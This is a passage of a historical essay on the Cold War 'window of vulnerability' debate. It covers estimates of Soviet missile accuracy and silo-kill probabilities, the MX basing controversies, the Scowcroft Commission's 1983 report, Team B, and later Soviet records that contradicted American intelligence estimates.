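Random errors largely cancel in a big attack. If each of 1,000 silos independently has a 72 percent chance of destruction, the attacker will destroy 720 on average, and nine times out of ten the total will be within about 25 of that. Bias does not cancel this way because many warheads share it. If Soviet maps place one silo 20 meters south of its true position, they probably misplace its neighbors in the same way, and the warheads aimed at that field will land on average 20 meters too far south. Missiles launched from neighboring silos also pass through the same irregularities in the earth's gravity, and their warheads fall through the same winds. Bunn and Tsipis compare random error to 2,000 rolls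 of a die, whose average is almost certain, and a shared error to a single roll. Using more warheads does not help, since they miss in the same direction.

A small bias hardly matters, because a warhead that lands 100 meters off is still well inside the 300 meters at which it destroys the silo. But a bias of about 185 meters lowers the 72 percent to 62 and the 45 percent to 38, and a bias of about 280 meters lowers them to 50 and 31.

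The disagreement was over how large the bias would be in a war. Richard Garwin, the physicist who had proposed putting steel rods around the silos, told The New York Review of Books that the bias changed every time the Americans fired a new model of missile, or an old one over a slightly different range, and that no one had ever calculated the new bias in advance. Engineers removed it afterward by adjusting the guidance system until the test shots hit their targets. In a war both countries would fire north over the Arctic, along routes that neither had tested, and they would have no chance to adjust the guidance after the first shots. Leitenberg reports an analysis of American tests in the early 1970s in which the bias was sometimes larger than the CEP.

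Alan MacLaren, an Air Force colonel in the Pentagon office responsible for strategic systems, replied that gravity and the atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". Satellites had by then mapped the earth's gravity in some detail, but the atmosphere was harder to predict. According to one estimate in the essay, a jet stream of 180 knots could by itself push a warhead about 325 meters off target, though an attacker with a good forecast could correct for part of that. Neither Garwin nor the Air Force could settle the matter without flying missiles over the polar route. Garwin's argument shows that a large bias was possible, which is enough to worry an attacker, but not that one was likely.

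James Schlesinger agreed with Garwin while he was secretary of defense. In secret Senate testimony in March 1974, later declassified, he said that neither country could acquire a "high confidence first strike" because neither could know how accurate its missiles would be in the real world. He wanted both the American president and the Soviet leadership to know this.

### Cautious assumptions for the defender and the attacker

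The cautious estimate could be 90 or 45 percent, depending on who is making it. An American planner who is unsure of the Soviet CEP assumes the smallest value the evidence allows, and also chooses the other numbers to favor the attacker. A Soviet planner who fears a failed attack assumes the largest CEP, the least reliable missiles and the hardest silos. The two can therefore reach figures 40 points apart even if they agree on all the evidence.

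An estimate made for the defender's purposes can mislead when it is treated as the attacker's expectation. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin raised this problem in "Strategic Vulnerability: The Balance Between Prudence and Paranoia" (*International Security*, 1976). They argued that the usual calculations left out difficulties, such as fratricide, that would matter greatly to anyone planning the attack. Bunn and Tsipis made the same complaint in 1983, writing that Congress and the public generally saw only the results of an idealized, nearly flawless attack.

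An Air Force paper that Senator John Warner released in May 1983 included a chart of how many American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack. According to Leitenberg, the chart gave a range of 10 to 35 percent for an attack that year and 1 to 7 percent for one in 1989. The ranges reflected American uncertainty about the yield, accuracy and reliability of Soviet weapons. The paper stated openly that the chart did not address the Soviets' own uncertainties, such as whether the United States would launch its missiles during the attack.

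Bunn and Tsipis concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the ICBMs, and that quoting a single two-digit percentage was "grotesquely misleading". They acknowledged that their own 45 percent figure required all five numbers to turn out badly at once, which was unlikely, but said that fratricide and any two of the other setbacks would keep the result below 55 percent. The numbers could also turn out better than expected for the attacker. If the CEP were 10 percent smaller than expected instead of larger, the 72 percent would rise to 78. The upper part of the range matters as much to an American deciding whether to protect the silos as the lower part does to a Soviet general.

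### The Congressional Budget Office's simulations

Analysts can avoid choosing between the two kinds of caution by calculating the whole range of outcomes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a study for the Senate Budget Committee, did this with a computer model that the Rand Corporation had developed for the Air Force. The model simulated the same attack 25 times, each time drawing new values for the accuracy, yield and reliability of the missiles and for the hardness of the silos.

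The study's main case allowed only one explosion at each silo. The attacker still fired two warheads at each one, but the second was a backup in case the first never arrived. If each warhead is 75 percent reliable, at least one of the two arrives 94 percent of the time.

| Soviet CEP | Expected share of ICBMs destroyed | Range with 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet (about 460 meters) | about 40% | 30–55% |
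| 1,200 feet (about 370 meters) | about 55% | 40–70% |
| 600 feet (about 180 meters) | over 90% | 75–95% |

The study attributed the first two accuracies to the Soviet missiles then entering service and expected the third from a new generation, no earlier than the middle or late 1980s. The ranges are wide because each run applies its values to the whole Soviet force, so the errors don't cancel. The limits are rough because, with 25 runs, the most extreme 5 percent at either end amounts to one or two simulations.

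The 55 percent in the second row is well below the 72 percent from which Bunn and Tsipis started, mostly because of fratricide. If only one warhead can explode at each silo, Bunn and Tsipis's figure falls to 59 percent. The missiles themselves differed less in their ability to destroy silos. The Congressional Budget Office assumed warheads of 1.5 megatons, while Bunn and Tsipis, writing after American intelligence had cut its estimates, assumed about a third of that yield but better accuracy. These two differences nearly cancel, so R is about 1.1 times the CEP in the Congressional Budget Office's study and 1.2 times in Bunn and Tsipis's.

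A Soviet planner could try to explode two warheads at each silo. The first would have to explode well above the silo to avoid throwing up debris, and the second would have to arrive with split-second timing. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that at a CEP of 1,200 feet, this tactic would destroy 8 percent more of the force if it worked and 10 percent less if it failed. The attacker could also keep spare missiles ready to replace any that failed soon after launch. If both the double explosions and the replacements succeeded, the attack would destroy slightly less than 70 percent of the force, which the office considered probably the worst attack that American missiles could face.

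### Improving accuracy

The doubts about a Soviet attack were strongest when the missiles were only just accurate enough to destroy silos. Bunn and Tsipis noted that the accuracy of American and Soviet ICBMs had roughly doubled every seven years, and they expected the Soviet Union to halve its CEP again by the late 1980s or the 1990s. With a CEP of 125 meters, a working warhead has a 98 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. An attack with two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of the force even if all five setbacks occurred. The United States, and possibly the Soviet Union, was also developing warheads that could pass through dust clouds.

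An error of 10 or 20 percent in estimates of accuracy or hardness matters little if the attacker's missiles are twice as accurate as they need to be. Only missile failures and the defender's response would then limit the damage. The technical doubts therefore weakened the claim that a window was already open in 1983, but they could not show that the silos would be safe in 1993. A government that needs most of a decade to field a new missile has to decide based on forecasts. Proponents of rearmament had a point here, which the 45 percent figure does not refute. All these calculations also assumed that American estimates of Soviet accuracy were correct, but Soviet records later showed that the missiles were less accurate.

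Unlike Nitze, Bunn and Tsipis concluded from the trend that the two countries should agree on strict limits on missile flight tests. Without tests, neither side could gain confidence in more accurate missiles, and the uncertainty that discouraged an attack would last.

### The MX in Minuteman silos

Attacking 1,000 silos is hard partly because there are so many. The plan to put 100 ten-warhead MX missiles into Minuteman silos offered a much smaller and more valuable set of targets.

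The Soviet Union had about 100 ICBMs that each carried a single very large warhead. These were far too few to attack the whole Minuteman force, but there was one for every MX. Bunn and Tsipis supposed that the Soviet Union fitted these missiles with its most accurate guidance system and aimed one at each MX silo, followed by one half-megaton warhead. Even with fratricide and the unfavorable variations included, the attack would destroy 77 percent of the MX force. The Soviet Union would use 200 warheads to destroy 770, or about one for every four destroyed. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, an attack on the Minuteman force would use about two Soviet warheads for each American warhead destroyed.

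The MX, which was meant to close the window, would also have given the Soviet Union a stronger motive to attack. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1978 that an MX force in silos could destroy more than 90 percent of the Soviet ICBMs if launched first, but would be vulnerable if it was not. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who feared an American attack would have had a strong incentive to destroy the MX force before it could be used. On these figures, the MX would have been a better target in these silos than the missiles already there.

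### What the calculations leave out

The models calculate how many silos an attack would destroy and assume that the missiles are still inside. Harold Brown told Congress in 1977 that launching the missiles before Soviet warheads arrived was not American policy, but that it was "not our policy never to do that either". A Soviet planner therefore could not quantify the chance of such a launch. The models also leave out submarines at sea and bombers. The Soviet Union could not easily have hit the bombers at the same time as the silos.

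The percentages also leave out civilian casualties, which Bunn and Tsipis put at 20 to 40 million for an attack with more than 2,000 explosions near the ground. They were certain that the United States would respond, and expected the war to grow until it destroyed both countries. Nitze thought that a president might hold back even after such losses, and more precise estimates of CEP cannot settle that disagreement.

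The calculations also cannot determine how much confidence an attacker would need. Bunn and Tsipis thought that no government would take such a large gamble without being almost certain of success. That is convincing for a government at peace, which can choose not to attack. The Congressional Budget Office also considered a government that believes nuclear war is about to begin anyway and wants to reduce the damage to its own country. Such a government might think it worthwhile to destroy half of the American ICBMs. Its decision would depend on how certain the war seemed and on what the surviving American submarines and bombers could still do. A modest improvement in missile accuracy would not change either of these.

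The formula is even less able to measure the political pressure that Nitze feared, which required only that leaders believe the 90 percent figure. The technical doubts could reduce that pressure only if leaders knew about them, and Schlesinger's testimony about them was secret when he gave it.

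## The Scowcroft Commission's judgment in 1983

For most of the 1970s, the Air Force worked on a new missile, the MX, without knowing where to put it. *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program* (Medalia, 1981) dates the Air Force's request to 1971 and counts more than 30 mobile schemes that the United States had considered since the early 1960s. Congress repeatedly insisted that any new ICBM be mobile, because a fixed silo would become easier to destroy as Soviet missiles improved.

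Brent Scowcroft, who later chaired the commission, thought the Air Force had brought this difficulty on itself. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Brent Scowcroft, 1987* (1987), he said the Air Force should simply have told Congress that the Minuteman was getting old. Instead, it argued that Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and that the country needed a missile that could survive them, because it expected Congress to find this more persuasive. It then had to solve a problem that proved "virtually insoluble", at least with a single weapon. If Scowcroft was right, silo vulnerability became prominent partly because it helped the Air Force win support for a new missile, though the silos may also have been vulnerable.

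### Shelters and closely spaced silos

The Ford administration had planned to move each missile along a buried trench, until engineers found that the trench would magnify the force of any explosion inside it. In September 1979 Carter chose multiple protective shelters instead. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, 200 missiles would have moved among some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest, or 23 shelters for each missile. Von Hippel writes that the vehicles carrying the missiles would have needed 8,000 miles of special roads.

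A Soviet planner who did not know which shelters held missiles would have had to attack all of them. Aiming two warheads at each shelter would have taken 9,200 warheads, far more than the 5,000 or so on all Soviet ICBMs, to destroy 2,000 American warheads. Even one warhead per shelter would have used up most of the Soviet ICBM warheads.

But the Soviet Union could have built more warheads, and the United States would then have had to add shelters or defend them with interceptor missiles. SALT II would have limited Soviet warheads, but the Senate never approved it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that no one could yet predict the number of shelters or the cost. The commission later doubted that a new shelter would cost less than a new Soviet warhead. Nevada and Utah also opposed the shelters.

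Reagan rejected Carter's shelter plan in October 1981, although Nitze had long wanted a system of this kind. Scowcroft considered this a mistake. He thought the administration rejected the plan partly for its real flaws and partly because it came from Carter and looked like "an arms control gimmick". Earlier that year, Scowcroft had served on a panel led by the physicist Charles Townes. Most of its members recommended silos in a layout that could be expanded into a shelter system, but the administration largely ignored their advice. John Deutch, who later served on the commission, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John Deutch, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the administration had put domestic politics ahead of national security.

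In place of the shelters, the administration proposed to harden some existing silos and put the first MX missiles in them while it looked for something better. Medalia records that the administration recognized silos would do little to reduce the missiles' vulnerability. Critics replied that the silos would be the most attractive strategic targets in the country, since every one would contain a missile. In December 1981 the Senate voted 90 to 4 to limit spending on the hardening and to require a permanent plan by July 1983. Papers Past's *MX an N-bargaining chip?*, a newspaper report of November 1982, reports that Congress stopped the plan, which would have put 40 missiles in silos, because the missiles would still have been too vulnerable.

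In a letter to Congress on November 22, 1982, Reagan (1982) proposed putting 100 MX missiles in closely spaced, very hard silos near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The plan, nicknamed "Dense Pack", relied on fratricide among warheads aimed at neighboring silos, and on silos hard enough that one explosion could not destroy two of them.

Experts disagreed about whether Dense Pack would work. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called it "far and away the winner", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983), and said that schemes for overcoming it would not stand up to ninety seconds of scrutiny. Scowcroft thought it "probably unprovable", because a layman could only choose between experts who contradicted one another. Uncertainty about fratricide gave the Soviets a reason not to attack, but it also gave Congress a reason not to spend $23 billion. Congress rejected the plan in December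 1982.

### The commission and its task

On January 3, 1983, Reagan created the President's Commission on Strategic Forces by executive order and asked it to report by February 18 (Reagan Library, 1983). The commission reported its unanimous conclusions on April 6, after 28 full meetings and talks with more than 200 technical experts.

Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, had been President Ford's national security adviser. The ten other members included Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, and William Perry, who had directed Pentagon research under Carter. The seven senior counselors included Henry Kissinger and four former secretaries of defense. Two of the four, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, had already expressed doubts about parts of the case for a window. Nitze was not a member or a counselor.

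The commission's task was political as well as technical. In his announcement, Reagan asked it to consider the views of Congress carefully (Reagan Library, 1983). Scowcroft recalled that he at first expected to arrange "a decent burial for the MX", because he doubted that anyone could solve the problem. He and his colleagues met Les Aspin, Norman Dicks and other members of Congress to learn what they would accept.

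The 1987 interview describes the result as a package for three groups. Supporters of the MX would get it if they also accepted a small missile, and those who wanted only the small missile would have to accept the MX. A third group doubted that the country needed any new missile but would go along if the administration took arms control more seriously. Colin Gray, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* (1983), compared the report to a set meal with no substitutions.

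On March 23, while the commission was still at work, Reagan announced a research program on defenses against ballistic missiles. The commissioners had learned of it about a day earlier. They left it out of their report because, as Scowcroft put it, "it was only a speech".

### What the report said about the silos

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces accepted the main technical claim behind the window of vulnerability. It judged that the Soviet Union "now probably" had the numbers, reliability, accuracy and explosive power to destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force. It acknowledged that Soviet missiles might be somewhat less accurate in a war than on the test range, but gave no percentage and showed no calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a lower estimate that year, 70 to 75 percent.

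The commission nevertheless declined to recommend an urgent remedy for the silos. It wrote that their near-term vulnerability, "viewed in isolation", was "not a sufficiently dominant part of the overall problem of ICBM modernization" to justify closely spaced silos or a missile defense. But it expected the silos to become steadily less safe and thought that their "reasonable survivability" might not outlast the century. Its judgment was also conditional on the United States having a program under way to make its ICBMs survivable in the long term.

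According to the report, the public debate had focused on the wrong question. The Minuteman had once been accurate, cheap to run, easy to control and safe in its silo. Since then the government had looked for one large missile, based in one way, with all these qualities. It also wanted the missile quickly, within treaty limits on the number of launchers, and able to survive without help from the bombers or submarines. The commission dropped the demand that a single missile do everything, and with it the demand that the ICBMs survive on their own.

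### The timing argument

The commission thought protecting the silos could wait, mainly because the Soviet Union would have trouble destroying the bombers and the ICBMs in the same attack.

To catch American bombers on the ground, the Soviet Union had to use missiles from submarines near the coast, which took about 15 minutes to arrive. Those missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos, so it had to use ICBMs for that, and they took about 30. A Soviet planner could either launch everything at the same time or delay the submarines so that everything exploded at the same time. With these flight times, the two attacks look like this:

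| | Simultaneous launches | Simultaneous explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs leave | minute 0 | minute 0 |
| Submarine missiles leave | minute 0 | about minute 15 |
| Bomber bases destroyed | about minute 15 | about minute 30 |
| Silos struck | about minute 30 | about minute 30 |
| What the United States can save | ICBMs, if it fires them after the first explosions | most of the bombers on alert |

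If the explosions are simultaneous, the United States detects the ICBM launches and within moments orders its alert bombers to take off. They have about half an hour to get away, and a very high proportion escape.

If the Soviet Union launches against the bomber bases and the silos simultaneously, it destroys more of the bombers. But more than a quarter of an hour passes between the explosions at the bases and the arrival of the warheads at the silos. The commission wrote that Soviet leaders "should have no confidence" that a president would leave the ICBMs in their silos during that time. It called launching the ICBMs in that interval launch after attack, to distinguish it from launch on warning. After nuclear explosions on American soil, a president would know that the attack was real.

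In a footnote, the commission acknowledged a third possibility, that the Soviet Union could send thousands of warheads against the silos and leave the bomber bases alone at first. The alert bombers would escape, but the president would have to decide whether to launch the ICBMs based on radar and satellite warnings alone. Against such an attack, the commission relied on the bombers and submarines and on the many things that might go wrong for the attacker.

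The argument shows that the Soviet Union could not count on destroying both forces by surprise, even if every Soviet warhead were as accurate as Nitze feared. It is less effective against Nitze's scenario, in which half of the bombers survive but the president has only weapons suited to attacking cities. The commission partly answered this by saying that bomber weapons had "excellent accuracy", although they would take hours to reach their targets.

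The argument also depended on submarine missiles being inaccurate, and the commission expected them to be able to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s. The Soviet Union could then have struck silos and bomber bases together after a flight of about 15 minutes. Even in 1983, the ICBMs were safe only if the president could give the launch order in time. Gray pointed out that Soviet submarines might use the quarter of an hour to pin the missiles down or disrupt their command system. The commission made the link between the president and the forces its first priority for new spending.

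### Recommendations and costs

The commission recommended that the United States place 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos as soon as possible. Its main reasons were that the Soviet Union could destroy hardened American targets while the United States could not do the same in return, that the existing ICBMs were aging, and that canceling a missile four presidents had endorsed would suggest a lack of will. Another was that Soviet negotiators would concede little if the United States gave up its only new ICBM. As a precedent, the commission cited the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which it thought the Soviet Union had signed only because the United States was building a defense of its own.

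The second recommendation was a new missile with one warhead, later nicknamed Midgetman. It would weigh about 15 tons, against nearly 100 for the MX. Design would begin at once, full-scale development in 1987 and deployment in the early 1990s. An attacker who hit one of these missiles would destroy only one warhead, and the missile's small size would let the Air Force move it around. *2 Panels Urge a Halt in Nuclear Testing* reported Senator Albert Gore's description of an Air Force analysis in which the launchers would patrol 5,000 square miles of military land and spread over 15,000 on warning. To cover the larger area with explosions, the Soviet Union would have had to use almost all of its land-based missiles. A Defense Department official confirmed this reading but cautioned that the launchers might not spread out fast enough.

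Third, the commission wanted arms control treaties to count warheads instead of launchers. If a treaty limits only launchers, each side gains by putting as many warheads as it can on each launcher, which makes the launcher a better target. Suppose each side has 5,000 ICBM warheads. If the defender puts them on 500 missiles, the attacker can aim two warheads at every missile and use only 1,000. If the defender has 5,000 missiles with one warhead each, the attacker needs 10,000, twice as many as it has.

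The commission compared its program with the administration's plan for closely spaced silos, using Defense Department figures in 1982 dollars:

| Program | Cost, 1984–88 |
|---|---|
| 100 MX in closely spaced silos | $22.9 billion |
| The same, with extra shelters and a missile defense | $27.9 billion |
| 100 MX in Minuteman silos | $14.6 billion |
| Small missile and research on basing | $5.3 billion |
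| Commission's program in total | $19.9 billion |

The commission's program would have saved $3 billion over five years compared with closely spaced silos, but all of the savings would have come in the first four years. In 1988 the program would have cost $1.9 billion more, because full-scale development of the small missile would have started by then. The costs of building and deploying the missile would have come later. Gray warned that a force of single-warhead missiles needs a guidance system, a launcher and an armored truck for every warhead.

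### Two readings of the report

The report never uses the phrase "window of vulnerability", and readers have disagreed about what it implied about the idea. Many read it as a dismissal. On December 11, 1982, Reagan had said that the Soviet Union could destroy "virtually all" of America's land-based missiles in a single attack, and that this was the most pressing problem (Reagan Library, 1982). Four months later, his own commission said that the silos needed no immediate protection.

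Others read the report as a call to rearm. The National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of it in 2024, sees it as a warning about what happens when the United States fails to keep up with an adversary's nuclear weapons. Much of the text supports this. The commission called the Soviet buildup "well in excess of any military requirement for defense" and thought that superiority might embolden Soviet leaders to "raise the risks in a crisis". It wanted to redress the imbalance in accurate missiles "promptly". But the reprint omits the chapter with the judgment on the silos.

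The Scowcroft Commission agreed with the Committee on the Present Danger that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles that could destroy hardened targets and that it might exploit this lead by intimidation. The commission was more cautious about Soviet intentions, noting that the Soviets had not been known for taking large risks and that their weapons programs did not in themselves show a plan to attack. It did not believe that a disarming attack on the silos was a near-term danger in itself. It thought the urgent task was to threaten Soviet hardened targets in return, so it wanted the MX deployed in silos quickly, even if the missile was no safer there than the Minuteman.

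Scowcroft's own account doesn't fully support either reading. He called the window "a slogan" and said of the commission, "We didn't deny it. Nor did we accept it." But he also described a danger that Nitze had feared, saying that a Soviet lead in fast, accurate warheads could matter in a crisis resembling a game of chicken, because the United States would have to back down first.

### New missiles in old silos

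The commission proposed putting 100 MX missiles in ordinary silos, eighteen months after Congress had refused to put 40 in hardened silos because they would be too vulnerable. Robert Foelber objected in the Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) that this left the country's most serious strategic problem unsolved. He accepted the MX in silos only as an interim measure and wanted the small missile deployed before the end of the decade, pointing out that the first American ICBM had taken only four years from approval to deployment. He thought submarines and bombers could not make the prompt, limited attacks that deterrence required.

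Opponents of the MX had the opposite worry, that such powerful and exposed missiles were useful mainly to a country that fired first. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that the missiles would also have been a more valuable target than the Minutemen they replaced.

The commission replied that the timing problem and the uncertainties of a real attack protected the silos for the present. Scowcroft later said this protection would last about a decade. After that the small missiles would help, since the Soviet Union would gain less from destroying the MX force if it could not destroy the small missiles too. The commission had also deliberately chosen a number of MX missiles too small for a first strike on all the Soviet ICBMs. Scowcroft said the aim was to worry Soviet leaders without scaring them.

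The numerical part of this reply is weaker than it looks. One hundred MX missiles carry 1,000 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 500 Soviet ICBMs, out of nearly 1,400. But some Soviet missiles carried far more warheads than others. The commission counted 308 SS-18s and 330 SS-19s, and Medalia lists versions with ten and six warheads respectively. If every SS-18 and SS-19 carried that many, the 500 best targets would hold about 4,200 of the more than 5,000 Soviet ICBM warheads. The MX force could therefore have threatened most of the warheads by targeting fewer than half the missiles. Some MX missiles and warheads would have failed, but a cautious Soviet planner would not have relied on that.

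Gray supported the recommendation but called silo basing "a politically coerced choice". He also saw a tension in the case for it, because the more the MX frightened Soviet leaders, the more reason they had to destroy it. He thought such an attack unlikely, since Soviet leaders, probably already at war in Europe, would have to bet that the president would not launch the missiles in time.

### What the United States built

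Reagan endorsed the whole package on April 19, and Congress at first went along. Scowcroft recalled that the coalition did not survive the 1984 elections. The Defense Department had mostly accepted the small missile to get the MX, and Congress had mostly accepted the MX to get the small missile, so each accused the other of bad faith when support weakened. In March 1985, *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* (1985) still asked for 100 MX missiles, but Congress paid for only 50 to go into silos.

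The administration wanted to put another 50 MX missiles on trains. According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Backs MX Deployment on Roving Trains*, the plan would cost a total of $15 billion, and each train would carry two missiles and leave its base for the national rail network if an attack threatened. Scowcroft supported the plan but warned that in a surprise attack the parked trains would be far more vulnerable than missiles in silos. President George H. W. Bush canceled the rail plan in 1991 and the small missile in 1992, as the Cold War ended.

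The United States put 50 MX missiles in old silos and built neither of the mobile systems. The plan had shrunk from 200 missiles in a survivable system to 50 in vulnerable silos, which Zwart (2012) attributes to rivalry among the armed services, changing strategy, arms control, and especially the struggle between Reagan and his opponents in Congress. The Soviet Union came closer to following the commission's advice. Scowcroft noted that by 1987 it had two new mobile ICBMs, one with a single warhead.

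The American military continued to rely on the option of launching its silo-based missiles under attack. Scowcroft had wanted Soviet leaders to fear such a launch but thought it "very, very dangerous" to depend on it. Perry came to think the United States should give up its silo-based missiles altogether because, von Hippel reports, he feared they could cause an accidental nuclear war.

### What a panel with a political task can establish

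A commission of this kind can find a compromise that people who disagree are willing to sign, but their agreement is weaker evidence about missiles. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, endorsed the report and then testified in its support that the Soviet Union could launch a "very high confidence first-strike attack" on the ICBMs with a third of its own. The report's central argument was that Soviet leaders could have no such confidence while the United States also had bombers on alert. If Weinberger could support the recommendations while believing that the Soviets could have that confidence, the unanimous signatures do not show what each member thought about the window.

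The commission also made no new measurement of Soviet missile accuracy. It reviewed the available intelligence, so its statement that almost all the silos were at risk was only as reliable as the underlying estimates, which Soviet records later contradicted. It inferred what Soviet leaders wanted from the weapons they had built and how they had behaved, and Nitze had drawn his conclusions from much the same facts.

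Anyone who knows the flight times and the limits of submarine missiles can check the timing argument without relying on the commission's authority, and could have done so before 1983. The commission added the public support of a bipartisan group of former officials, who said that fixing the silos' vulnerability could wait, in a report that gave advocates of the MX most of what they wanted.

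## Intelligence estimates compared with Soviet records

The Scowcroft Commission accepted American intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet missile accuracy when it judged that almost all American silos were at risk. The agencies gave their joint view about once a year in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet strategic forces, and an agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The government has since declassified many of these estimates, so historians can now compare them with Soviet documents.

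In 1974, when the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBMs, the agencies agreed that the missiles' CEP was no better than about 470 meters. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 meters. By these estimates, Podvig explains, the Soviet Union could not yet do great damage to American silos and probably would not be able to until the middle or late 1980s. Over the next four years the estimates became much more alarming.

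### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller, believed that the NIEs underestimated Soviet progress. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed to President Ford in August 1975 that outsiders analyze the same data in competition with the agencies. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again for a competing analysis in April 1976. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

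Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions and the third with Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, which Richard Pipes led. Nitze sat on its advisory panel while he was helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger. Team B first met on August 18, 1976, according to the minutes, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*. The members had at most twelve weeks to read the evidence and write. In their report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), they acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

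Team B mainly criticized the intelligence agencies' methods. The agencies could learn from satellites and listening posts what the Soviet Union was building, but not why. Team B argued that they had inferred Soviet motives by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies supposed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough weapons to deter one. Team B instead drew on Soviet history, military doctrine and speeches, and concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every kind of force. It thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

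The report did not systematically compare Soviet and American forces or assess whether the Soviet Union would achieve its aims. Even if the report was right about those aims, a window of vulnerability also required Soviet missiles that could destroy the silos. One of the technical panels examined that question in a separate report on ICBM accuracy. The agencies at first disputed the panel's conclusions, but Podvig notes that after 1976 the NIEs generally put the CEP of the first MIRVed missiles at about 400 meters instead of 470.

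The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered it legitimate to invite outside critics but thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the findings of the panel on objectives. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. The committee said the technical panels had "clearly made a constructive contribution", but it did not try to determine which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that no one could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was correct. Soviet records later made it possible to check the estimates of missile accuracy, and they do not support the change in those estimates that followed the technical panel's work.

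### The flight tests of 1977

The revision of the estimated CEP from 470 to 400 meters made little difference to the number of silos at risk. A larger revision followed after the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles in October 1977. Podvig thinks American analysts took these for the new generation they had expected in the early to middle 1980s. They therefore estimated the missiles' CEP at 220 to 280 meters, about what they had forecast for that generation.

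In a 2024 article, von Hippel blames Team B for pushing later CIA estimates toward the worst case. Judging by the sequence of events, Team B seems to have been only part of the cause. The agencies might have misread the 1977 tests even if Team B had never met, though its criticism may have made them less willing to give a reassuring estimate.

An NIE completed in January 1979 projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. It expected about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos to survive a similar American attack. For so few Minuteman silos to survive, each Soviet warhead would need about an 87 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target. At the 75 percent reliability that Bunn and Tsipis assumed, both warheads would fail to arrive at about 62 silos, so at least that many would survive however accurate the missiles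 were. The projection must have assumed much more reliable missiles or replacements for those that failed.

By 1981 the agencies were somewhat more cautious. They estimated that a "well-executed" Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos then and about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

The new estimates also affected arms control. Gordon's National Journal article *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* reports that the Carter administration first concentrated on limiting the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Once the SS-19 also appeared able to destroy silos, the administration became willing to accept a Soviet suggestion to limit all MIRVed land-based missiles.

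### The CIA changes its mind about the SS-19

In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was too inaccurate to threaten silos. It raised its estimate of the missile's CEP to about 400 meters, an increase that a Pentagon official described to Gordon as "better than a third". The historian John Prados, whom Podvig cites, gives a larger revision, from about 220 to 390 meters. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed in a footnote and kept its earlier figure.

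The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that the two agencies interpreted the same observations of Soviet tests differently. An observer can record where a warhead lands but may have to infer its intended target. A former national security official told the newspaper that the revision "shakes my confidence in our ability to know what the Soviets are doing".

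Some officials thought the change made little practical difference because the agencies still considered the SS-18 accurate enough. It carried about 3,000 warheads in total, enough to aim three at each Minuteman silo. Their argument was reasonable if the SS-18 estimate was correct, but Soviet documents indicate that the SS-18 was hardly more accurate than the SS-19.

### The Kataev papers

Vitalii Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. His papers, now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, contain notes he made at the time and copies of official documents. Podvig used them to reconstruct data on the accuracy, warheads and silos of the Soviet missile force.

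Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error instead of the CEP. For the usual scatter of warheads, the maximum error is about 2.3 times the CEP, so Podvig divided the Soviet figures by 2.3 to make them comparable. A CEP of 370 meters therefore corresponds to a maximum error of about 850 meters in the documents.

| Soviet missiles | American figures for CEP | CEP in the Kataev papers |
|---|---|---|
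| First MIRVed missiles, in service from 1974 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| New SS-18 and silo-based SS-24, in service from 1987–88 | about 180 m (Congressional Budget Office forecast, 1978) | 220 m |

The original estimate of 470 meters greatly overstated the accuracy of the first MIRVed missiles, and the revision after 1976 increased the error. The 1974 forecast for the next generation also overestimated Soviet engineering. But the agencies judged at the time that a serious threat to the silos was unlikely before the middle or late 1980s, which was closer to the truth than anything they wrote in the following decade. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of 220 meters, but it decided to develop them only in 1983, the same year the Scowcroft Commission reported that the Soviets probably already had the accuracy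 needed to threaten the silos.

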